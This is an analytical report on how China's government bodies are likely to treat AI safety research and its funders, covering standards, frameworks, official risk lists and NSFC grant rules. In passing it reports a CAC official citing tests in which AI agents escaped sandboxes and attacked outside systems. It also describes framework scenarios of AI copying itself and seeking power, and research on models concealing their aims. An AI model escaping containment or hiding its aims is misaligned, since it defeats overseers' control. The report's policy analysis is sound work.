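# How the Chinese government is likely to treat AI safety research and those who fund it

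## The question and the parts of the Chinese state that matter

AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. In China, universities, state laboratories, companies and a few independent groups do this work. The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) can fund it, use it, ignore it or stop it. Anyone thinking of funding this research, particularly from abroad, needs some idea of which response to expect.

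In May 2023, a reader on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, asked how the Chinese government would respond to a technical alignment project in China with significant funding. The reader was commenting on *AI Safety in China* (2023), a new post in which Lao Mein, a pseudonymous Chinese writer, urged funders to pay for such work. Lao Mein's theory was that well-paid researchers would build a field and the field would sway officials. "The most likely response from the government is nothing," Lao Mein answered, adding that any official interest in the subject would have been a comfort.

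That was a one-line forecast, offered without evidence, and the same post contains a warning that Beijing is hard to predict. But it was plausible at the time, because few ministries would have a policy on so small a field. Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment.

The forecast needs testing again because the reason behind it has weakened. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an official Chinese framework first described a future AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Officials who care about a subject may fund the people working on it or may start to examine their other sources of funding.

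### What the words mean

Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might train a model to ask before it deletes files, then check whether it still asks when asking slows it down. Other safety researchers measure what existing models do, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or behaves better when it detects a test. Chinese teams have published on both questions. *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 account from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, pairs their papers almost one for one with Western studies. The Chinese field, whose technical staff Lao Mein had put at ten or fewer, now has a body of published research. Frontier AI safety is the part of the field that deals only with severe risks from the most advanced models.

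Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but Chinese usage is looser. No settled Chinese definition existed at the end of 2025, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) by CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University. The centre proposed that control is lost when a system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Any system that misses its goal would meet the first condition, even if people could still stop it. One glossary entry, on terrorists who learn from an AI model how to make chemical or nuclear weapons, concerns loss of control over knowledge. A Chinese official who warns of loss of control may therefore mean something quite different from an AI system that people cannot stop.

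The most troublesome word is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy documents, defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Officials writing in Chinese never have to choose between the two. A 2025 national standard for generative AI services has "security" in its official English title. CSET's translation of it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), mostly uses "safety", because the translators judged that the drafters were writing mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

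Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that China's 2025 generative AI standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list of risks, including "undermining national unity". One set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to drafting the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as an example of the latter, so a model can fail this kind of safety test by answering accurately.

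The stock phrase *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*, "equal weight to development and *anquan*", is also ambiguous. It appears among the principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of China's main guidance document on AI risk. An engineer can take it to mean building AI quickly while keeping it from causing accidents, and a police officer can take it to mean letting the economy grow while protecting the state. The official English does not resolve the ambiguity, since the first edition, which a European standards project reprinted as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and "security" in the opening principle.

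The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, is clearer about what he means by *anquan*. *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) places the coordination of development and *anquan* among the major principles of Party rule. In September 2026 he published another essay, this time on AI, and called for a system to prevent and control its risks. Some of what he called for may be AI safety in the Western sense, but one of the six risks he listed was a threat to the political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A funder therefore learns little from an official's praise of AI *anquan* unless the official says which harm he means.

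### Who can give and who can forbid

No single body controls Chinese AI policy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan mapped more than a dozen bodies involved in it and cautioned that outsiders have no clear view of the turf wars among them. Nine bodies matter most for a safety project.

- The Party centre (Xi, the Politburo and the Party commissions that stand over the ministries) sets the priorities that everyone else must follow, and can overrule any other body.
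- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans that hand ministries their tasks, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, can keep a chatbot off the market, because developers must file a model with it before a public launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry, and can give safety work a place in industrial policy or, under a 2025 regulation, require an ethics review of sensitive research.
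- The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, can investigate a project's staff and their foreign contacts.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology, or science ministry, advises the leadership on research and pays for large national projects.
- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, can give a scientist a grant or turn one down, and has no power to stop work that someone else funds.
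- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, can turn a researcher's test into one that regulators use when they examine a company's model.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, tests AI models and can give a new safety test its first official user.

China's leaders guide officials through the wording of speeches and plans as much as through orders. In April 2025 Xi spoke to the Politburo about monitoring AI risks, giving early warning of them and responding to emergencies. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that itself works on AI safety, points out that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 uses nearly the same words. Ministries then added the theme to their own programmes. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised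 to speed up a framework for controlling AI safety risks. A lower-level official who wants to support a safety project can now cite the plan, but it gives little help in choosing one because the only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

Lower-level bodies write the detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls one of them, TC260, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 works closely with the regulator, the CAC, which guided the drafting of the new framework according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. Sheehan says the CAC spent most of the past five years on what its officials call "content security", but in the last two or so has widened its attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This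 partly reconciles Colville's picture with the more hopeful one. The tests that companies must already pass focus heavily on political content, while the concern with loss of control appears mostly in a guidance document from which new standards are still emerging.

The filing rule covers services offered to the public, so a laboratory that studies models and publishes papers may never deal with the CAC. It is more likely to have contact with the state through its university, its grant applications or the police.

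### Four responses, sometimes several at once

"Nothing" is one of four things officials can do about a project. The examples here are invented.

| Response | What officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No response | They do not act. | Two researchers in Hangzhou publish papers on how language models store facts. A private donor pays them. No official reads the papers. |
| Tolerance | They know about the project and let it continue. | An alignment reading group in Chengdu tells the district office about its meetings. An official asks for the speakers' names and never calls again. |
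| Adoption | They give it money, status or a task. | A Beijing team builds a test for deceptive answers, and TC260 invites the team to help draft a standard. |
| Restriction | They limit or stop it. | A Shenzhen group with a foreign grant plans to interview engineers about AI in the power grid. Security officers tell the host university to cancel the interviews. |

No response and tolerance look alike from outside because the work continues in both cases. Lao Mein evidently meant no response, since the forecast rested on official indifference. Within months there was some small evidence against indifference, at least in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* reports that in late 2023 the city's AI industry association held a forum on AI safety and alignment together with the government of Xuhui district. Lending the district's name to the event was a mild form of adoption, but the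 support came from local officials and went to a domestic trade body, so a foreign donor can't infer much from it.

It also shows why a forecast shouldn't treat "the government" as a single actor. Xuhui could co-host a forum without any ministry having a view on alignment. In the same months, Shanghai and Guangdong were issuing their own policies on advanced AI, with provisions on testing models and, in one of the two, on early warning of risks from artificial general intelligence. Universities also make their own decisions, so one may house a safety laboratory that another would turn away because its administrators dislike the funder.

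The overlap is just as marked at the national level. Asia Society's 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, lists the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the science ministry, the MSS, the foreign ministry, the police and the army among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI, and finds that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate its risks. Technical expertise and authority tend to be held by different people. People told Sheehan that when some Chinese experts pressed for a national AI safety institute in 2024, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC.

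One project can draw different responses in the same month. Suppose a Shanghai laboratory tests whether AI agents obey an order to shut down. The district gives it cheap office space, CAICT borrows its test, and the science ministry has never heard of it. Meanwhile, an MSS officer visits the laboratory's American partner at a hotel and advises him to stop collecting data from Chinese companies. Each official is doing his own job, and no one needs to reconcile their actions unless the matter reaches someone senior enough to do so. If it does, the stronger body wins, so the district's support wouldn't protect the laboratory from the MSS.

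### Whose money it is

Lao Mein's reader asked about "significant funding" without saying where it would come from. We can roughly estimate the scale from Lao Mein's guess that competent graduates would cost about $30,000 a year or more, and star researchers perhaps a few million. Ten graduates would need about $300,000 a year in salaries, and a single star could cost ten times as much. A small team of graduates could escape notice for years, but hiring a famous professor away from a state laboratory would be noticed.

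The source of a project's money matters more to an official than the amount. State money comes from the NSFC, the science ministry, a city or another public body, so a state-funded project already has the backing of at least one part of the government, and other officials can see that a colleague approved it. In exchange, the researchers work on the topics set out in the funding call.

Private Chinese money comes from companies and individual donors. A company that pays its own staff to test its own models is doing ordinary business, and the work may help it get those models through CAC review. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. When an individual pays a few independent researchers, no official backs the project, and it has no foreign connection to attract attention. A forecast of "nothing"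 is most likely to be right in this case.

Foreign money comes from donors outside mainland China. Even before anyone has judged the research, a foreign nonprofit needs either a registered office, or a Chinese partner and a filing with the police. A study of shutdown behaviour that the NSFC could fund as a routine grant could become a matter for the security services if a foundation in California paid for it.

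A foreign-linked project is work in China that has foreign money, staff, partners or direction. Any one of these is enough, so a project with only Chinese funding can still be foreign-linked. For example, a founder in Beijing who pays every salary out of savings but takes research advice from a board in London is running a foreign-linked project.

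## How China's leaders rank AI safety against growth and political control

An official assessing a safety project, whoever funds it, will consider what China's leaders want from AI. They mostly want economic growth. They also insist that AI must not weaken the Party's control over politics and information, and they back that demand with binding rules. Preventing severe risks from frontier models ranks below both. Concern about those risks has risen quickly since 2024, and Xi now voices it himself, but so far it has led to much guidance and few obligations.

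### How a priority moves down the system

Priorities often first appear in a speech by Xi. On 30 January 2026 he spoke about future industries to the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen most senior officials. Qiushi (2026), the Party's main theory journal, printed the speech in its 1 June issue for officials across the country to study.

How far a concern has moved from speeches toward technical standards is a better guide to how much it matters to China's leaders than how often they mention it, because each step takes more effort than the last. Any ministry can repeat a slogan, but a test that every AI company must pass needs experts, laboratories and someone willing to punish failure.

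In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". A specialist interviewed by China Media Project said that no document this senior had previously referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control. The specialist added that the system's form was open to debate. The legislature later amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026. The legal scholar Zhang explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that the amended law contains its first article on AI, which supports basic research and calls for ethics rules, risk monitoring and new methods of supervision. The article is binding but too general for a company to work out which tests to run.

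| Kind of text | What it makes people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi, or the official account of a Politburo session | Officials adopt the wording and look for ways to show they have acted on it. | The April 2025 session on AI |
| Central Committee decision or five-year plan | Ministries put the item into their own work programmes. | The July 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system |
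| State Council plan | Ministries and provinces carry out tasks, sometimes against numerical targets. | The 2025 "AI+" plan |
| Law | Companies and officials must comply, usually once detailed rules exist. | The amended Cybersecurity Law |
| Technical standard | Companies follow it if a regulator or customer checks. | The 2025 standard for generative AI services |
| Governance framework | Nobody has to do anything, but drafters use it to choose future standards. | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
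| Journal article or think tank report | Officials may read it. Its weight depends on who wrote it. | CAICT's reports on AI safety |

Standards for labelling AI-generated content have advanced faster than those for loss of control, even though both started in the same document. In January 2025, four months after the first edition of its framework, TC260 published a draft map of 24 existing and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the map included planned standards on loss of control and alignment, along with a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer report, some of the labelling standards were already in effect. The gap reflects both political preference and technical difficulty. Labels help regulators trace what people publish, an old concern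 of the CAC. They are also much easier to specify, since no engineer knows how to certify that a powerful model will stay under control.

### Growth has the numbers

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets a target penetration rate for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Its passage on safety covers opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination but sets no numerical targets. A provincial official can report the number of installed AI systems to Beijing, but has no comparable count of accidents prevented.

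The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the adoption drive and makes "coordinating development and security" a guiding principle. *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, by the research firm China Policy, attributes this principle to Beijing's view that its threat environment is the most dangerous since the reform era began. The firm says Beijing has steadily widened what it counts as a security matter, from technology and data to food, energy and biology.

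Xi put growth first when he led the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025. He called on the country to mobilise its resources, rely on its own technology and "prioritize application-oriented development", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The same session also produced the request for risk monitoring that later entered the five-year plan. A month earlier, the premier's annual report to the legislature had added large models and robots to its ambitions without addressing AI safety, although Concordia AI found a first mention of "integrating safety and ethics" in the accompanying NDRC report.

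Senior Party writing in 2026 has the same emphasis. CAICT's president, Yu (2026), repeats Xi's view that faster development of AI is a strategic question for China in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey by Qiushi's economics editors and a state research institute places the country in the "first tier" of global AI.

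When officials do defend AI safety, they usually argue that it helps growth. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes before he can accelerate with confidence. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes development as a "flywheel" that needs a "safety core". People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published on the newspaper's theory page on 1 December, calls safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition of high-quality development.

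These comparisons are encouraging for researchers who make AI agents reliable enough for a bank or a factory, but less so for those who conclude that a certain kind of model should not be built yet. Beijing has already rejected American calls for a slowdown, though at least one senior legal scholar, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a national AI law that would let the State Council suspend the development of systems that threaten human survival. As Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports, he conceded that Chinese lawyers do not agree on whether the country needs such a law now, and the legislature has not treated one as urgent.

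### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published his essay on AI on 13 September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC runs. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives its title, which translates roughly as "Build a strong AI security barrier across the board and promote the healthy, orderly development of AI". The opening quotes Xi on advancing innovation, industry and applications and on improving regulation, so Chen presents his argument as a way of carrying out the leader's programme. He then sets out six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces in this order:

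1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up opposition. Chen describes a direct threat to the political system and its ideology.
2. **Cyberattack.** New American models find software flaws and link them into attacks, which puts China's critical infrastructure at risk.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies collect data with AI tools, and Chinese users send sensitive material abroad when they use foreign AI products.
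4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI hold others back through export controls, blacklists and closed models.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions spread bias, weaken trust and leave nobody clearly responsible.
6. **War.** Algorithms increasingly decide who sees, judges and strikes first.

By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China, a little over a third of the population, were using AI products. Chen opens the discussion of political security with this figure and treats it as a measure of how many people a hostile message could reach. An official working on the "AI+" targets would call it progress.

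Most of his six risks involve an adversary, usually a foreign one. None involves an AI system escaping its operators' control. The closest is social governance, where he worries about black-box algorithms and who is responsible for a machine's decisions. An alignment researcher could reasonably offer to help with both. But the same researcher might also look like the threat he describes under espionage. Suppose a foreign-funded team in Nanjing collects posts from Chinese forums and runs them through an American model to study how it handles political rumours. An MSS officer would see foreign money, bulk collection of Chinese data and its transfer abroad.

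Chen's order of risks fits his other writing. In April 2026 he listed six threats to the country, starting with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the technology contest between great powers (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). His emphasis does change, though. A year before the AI essay, he wrote in the same magazine that foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry posed the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025). In each essay the main danger comes from people hostile to China, as one would expect from the head of a counter-espionage service.

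The CAC had offered a different list twelve days earlier. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity bureau, named five risks, reported in Taiyuan News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was the technology's inherent fragility, since models are hard to interpret and a small change in the input can produce a wrong answer. The second was sudden leaps in capability. Wang Lihong said that the risk of "extreme loss of control" was now emerging and needed a high degree of vigilance. The evidence came from recent safety tests at large technology companies, in which AI agents had escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attacked real systems outside. The remaining risks were, in order, agents with too much access to a user's computer, misuse, and foreign "technological hegemony".

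Illegal content, the CAC's traditional focus, appeared only as one item under misuse. Wang Lihong works on network security, so the list partly reflects one bureau's work, and a deputy bureau director has far less influence than a minister. Still, an official of China's main AI regulator treated loss of control as a present problem on national television in the same month that the security minister left it out of his list of six. A project on containing AI agents might interest the CAC but make the MSS wary.

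### Frontier risk, from the Politburo down

The Politburo took up AI safety at two study sessions in early 2025. The session on 28 February was about "a safer China", and Xi placed AI risks under public security, alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. He wanted officials to act before such harms occurred. The April session was about AI itself, and was only the second on AI that Xi had chaired. The two sessions are strong evidence that AI risk has the leadership's attention, but weaker evidence that frontier AI safety does, because public security also covers problems such as contaminated vaccines and scam videos.

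The same limit applies to the revised National Emergency Response Plan, which the government released on 25 February 2025 to replace a version from 2005. The plan, which covers how China prevents, handles and recovers from major disasters, now lists AI safety among the risks that need monitoring, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI saw this as a move towards concrete measures, but noted that detailed ones for frontier risks had yet to appear. Officials know roughly how to respond to an outbreak among pigs, by testing, culling and closing roads, but nobody has published an equivalent procedure for an AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers.

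Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and devoted one of his four proposals to risk. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes him as saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily.

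Xi seems to have adopted vocabulary from TC260, a committee of engineers, which suggests that technical advisers had influenced the speech. He asked for attention to the "intrinsic and derivative risks" of AI, as The Straits Times reported, and TC260's framework had already sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use and those that follow indirectly for society. The speech should be read with some caution, though, because Xi was addressing a diplomatic gathering and talk of shared dangers served his case against American technology controls. In the same speech, he attacked countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others.

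The frameworks are the most detailed but have the least authority. The first edition describes a contest for control in which a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The second, from September 2025, adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence that could come before this, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

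Framework 2.0 also recommends that developers keep humans in charge of final decisions at critical stages, build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and remove sensitive information on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 safety measures across a system's life, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, and compares the upgrade to turning a declaration into an instruction manual. The framework remains optional. According to the same newsletter, the CAC has avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and instead keeps its influence by updating the framework every year.

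Sheehan and Singer give good reasons to think the framework matters within China. Universities, state institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it, and the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though a United Nations meeting was only a week away. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. But the framework lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them, so we can't tell from the text how much loss of control over AI matters compared with political content or job losses.

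The concern continued to change in 2026. In May, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. This idea is more practical than that of a machine competing with humans for power, and it covers an office assistant that deletes the wrong folder as well as a model that resists correction. Framework 3.0 followed in September, the third edition in three years.

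In November 2026 the journal Qiushi published an article on an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems. An article there makes its subject respectable for officials to discuss, but it gives them a task only if its author can give orders. Qiushi's contributors in 2026 ranged from Xi to the head of a research institute.

### A state think tank's lower ranking

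Unlike the frameworks, CAICT ranked the risks. In a November 2025 report, it scored them on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it has become. CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) a "medium-low" priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they already happen, though their harm is modest.

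CAICT still asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its method suits a ministry that has to decide what to fund and inspect this year, though a reader could fairly object to the arithmetic. An unlikely event that kills millions may deserve more effort than a likely one that exposes phone numbers, and a technology's immaturity is a reason to begin slow research early.

CAICT's laboratory work follows a similar order. Alongside the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating nine medium risk and two high. In tests where people described a program in words, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also seems to have stopped reporting some of its more unusual tests. ChinAI, the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that CAICT's safety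 benchmark of April 2024 covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

CAICT's ranking is now a year old, and the likelihood score is its most outdated part. When CAICT wrote it, escape from a test environment was mostly a laboratory scenario, but by September 2026 a CAC official was citing real cases. Under CAICT's own formula, such cases would move loss of control up the list, though perhaps only in its more limited form, where people lose control of individual agents.

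### Is the concern sincere?

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, think Beijing's concern about AI safety is real and growing. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, August 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. A year later, Sheehan and Singer thought the detail in Framework 2.0 might be giving "real weight" to rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic. Concordia AI reaches a similar conclusion from the steady spread of safety language through official plans. As a safety organisation, it has an interest in that conclusion, but its newsletters also record evidence against it. For example, at the CAC's World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert committee published a report on risks to human survival, but the official accounts of the main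 sessions did not mention AI safety.

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026) that control and adoption dominate and frontier risk has little institutional weight. Others have reached similar conclusions. Colville, at China Media Project, holds that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says the Party regards advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026) that the Chinese debate is quiet because the state controls it, and that outsiders shouldn't mistake the quiet for consent. If Wang is right, frightened citizens cannot push the government to act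 as they might elsewhere, and safety depends on experts persuading officials in private.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Sheehan and Singer also say that Beijing puts development ahead of risk in both its statements and its actions, and that concern about political content has driven its binding AI rules. The camps disagree about whether expert concern is turning into institutions that can spend money and give orders. The sceptics describe 2025 better, when there were targets for AI adoption and enforceable tests for content control, but only a paragraph on loss of control in an optional framework. The record since May 2026 favours the view that concern is growing. There are now guidelines for agents, a regulator has cited actual escapes, and the president talks about preventing loss of control. Growth and political security are still the top priorities.

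The Party's concern about AI safety can be real even if it stems from a desire for political control. As Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. The Party does not tolerate independent newspapers, and it has similar reasons to oppose AI systems that act independently. A wish for control can therefore lead it to fund some of the same research that a fear of catastrophe would, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings, monitoring agents, and stopping them.

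The readings lead to different predictions about research that isn't tied to products. If concern about frontier risk is real and growing, officials should start to back alignment work with no immediate customer, such as a study of whether a future model would hide its aims during testing. They should also welcome researchers who bring bad news, and follow the standards on labelling with standards on loss of control. If control and adoption dominate, officials should support work that makes models obedient, lawful and easy to sell. They would be indifferent to a team studying hidden aims, at least until it published something embarrassing about a national champion. "Alignment" would then often mean alignment with official values. CAICT noted that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious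 intentions.

Neither reading predicts hostility to alignment research as a subject, but they differ on what a foreign sponsor should expect. If leaders are growing more concerned about AI safety, some officials would have a reason to want the work despite its funding, while others would scrutinize the donor. If political control and AI adoption dominate, officials would still scrutinize the donor, but no one would defend the work.

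## How state money and regulation pay for safety research

The Chinese state funds some safety research through grants and public laboratories. It also requires companies to spend their own money on testing and labeling their AI products. Few of the grants mention safety or alignment, and most of the required company spending seems to go toward controlling content and data. Alignment researchers can use both sources of money, though usually under a label other than alignment.

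### How a scientist gets an NSFC grant

NSFC funds a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, which is close to alignment research. An AI system is explainable if people can work out why it gave an answer, and generalizable if it still works on material unlike its training data. According to NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), the programme addresses AI's poor robustness and explainability and its heavy dependence on data. Its larger purpose is to support a "dominant" position for China in international competition over science and technology.

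The 2025 round went through these steps:

1. On 24 January NSFC published the guide, which has 17 research directions.
2. Scientists could apply online from 1 to 20 March. Each applicant chose a direction, drafted a plan and a budget, and explained how the project would serve the programme's scientific goals.
3. The applicant's university or institute checked the application and completed a letter of commitment.
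4. NSFC reviewed the proposals. It normally asks outside specialists for written opinions and then has a panel compare the candidates. In this programme it gave priority to original research, new AI methods and uses of AI in science.
5. The research period for successful projects began on 1 January 2026. Their leaders must follow data-sharing rules and attend the programme's meetings.

Applicants need a senior professional title and experience of running basic research. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students can't apply. Applicants' employers must also be registered with NSFC as hosts, which rules out independent alignment researchers.

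| Type of grant | Number planned | Direct costs of each | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation (exploratory work) | About 15 | About 400,000 yuan | 3 years | 6 million yuan |
| Key support (established teams) | About 6 | About 3 million yuan | 4 years | 18 million yuan |
| Integration (large joint projects) | About 3 | 8–12 million yuan | 4 years | 24–36 million yuan |

The whole round totals 48 to 60 million yuan, or roughly $7 million to $8 million. A cultivation grant is worth about $18,500 a year, well below the $30,000 Lao Mein thought one competent graduate would cost. It can help a professor who already has a university salary, students and some computers, but it is too small to start a laboratory.

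### What an alignment researcher could apply for

None of the 17 directions mentions safety or alignment. Several would still suit a safety researcher who was willing to start from NSFC's question.

| What NSFC asked for | What a safety researcher might study |
|---|---|
| Theory of how deep learning works, including "grokking", in which a network abruptly learns a general rule after seeming only to memorise examples | Whether a dangerous ability could appear just as abruptly during training |
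| Mechanisms of large models, including chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers | Whether the written steps reflect how the model really reached its answer |
| Methods that combine logic with deep learning to prove theorems | Whether engineers can prove that an AI-written program stays within set limits |
| A new kind of large model that keeps memory separate from reasoning | Whether such a model is easier to inspect and correct |

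The last of these is an ambitious integration project. The team has to train a model from scratch, with at least 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Most of the other directions apply AI to subjects such as rare diseases, virtual cells, chemical reactions and structural metals.

Suppose a professor in Wuhan wants to study whether models conceal their reasoning. She could apply under NSFC's direction on large-model mechanisms, but she would have to show that her project advances the theory of large models. Reviewers would have no instruction to give credit for its relevance to loss of control. If she won, NSFC would be funding her methods without taking a position on the danger that motivated them. The grant would still help if a local official later asked about her work, because she could show that a national programme had approved it.

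The programme has since become smaller and less useful to her. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists about five key support projects at 2 million yuan each and four integration projects at 3 to 5 million each, with no cultivation grants. The total is 22 to 30 million yuan over three years, about half the previous round. The topics include fusion reactors, aircraft engines and diagnosing disease from tissue samples. One integration project, on the theory of how deep networks work, might still suit her. In an earlier guide, NSFC sought work on robustness and stability theory, which is closer to safety than most of the 2026 topics.

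The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) links the call's focus on scientific applications to a long-term effort to spread AI across the sciences, and perhaps to reach artificial general intelligence. A programme with that aim will fund explainability research mainly because scientists need models they can trust.

A safety researcher might do better in a neighbouring NSFC programme on intelligent software. One of its 2026 directions is formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) of software that combines neural networks with logical rules. NSFC planned about 12 grants of 2.8 million yuan each across 13 directions, so at most a few would go to verification.

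### Calls that name safety

State funders have occasionally offered grants explicitly for AI safety research. In December 2023 they announced a grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* led with "government funding for safety and alignment research". The announcement stood out because there had been so little such funding before. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) cites Concordia AI's finding that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, through NSFC or otherwise. The article left open whether the new grants marked a change. Judging by the 2025 and 2026 guides, safety did not become a regular heading in NSFC's main programme on explainable AI.

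Cities had begun to use the word "alignment" even earlier. In 2023 Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu all issued measures to promote large models or artificial general intelligence. Some of these called for research on aligning such systems with human intentions, Sixth Tone reported, and Beijing's called for ways to test their safety. These policy documents did not themselves fund research.

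Shanghai's later grants show what a city was ready to pay for. In April 2025 its science commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government support, invited proposals for basic research on large models. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025) gives nine technical directions, each with up to two one-year grants of 500,000 yuan. Two directions come close to safety:

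- models that can trace what they generate back to its source;
- methods for recognising AI-generated text, images and other media, which the commission justified by the security risks of such content.

Awarding every available grant in these two directions would cost the city 2 million yuan. One project in each direction could win a further 1 million yuan for excellent results. Regulators are also an obvious customer for the second direction, because they require labels on AI-generated content and need ways to find unlabeled AI-generated content.

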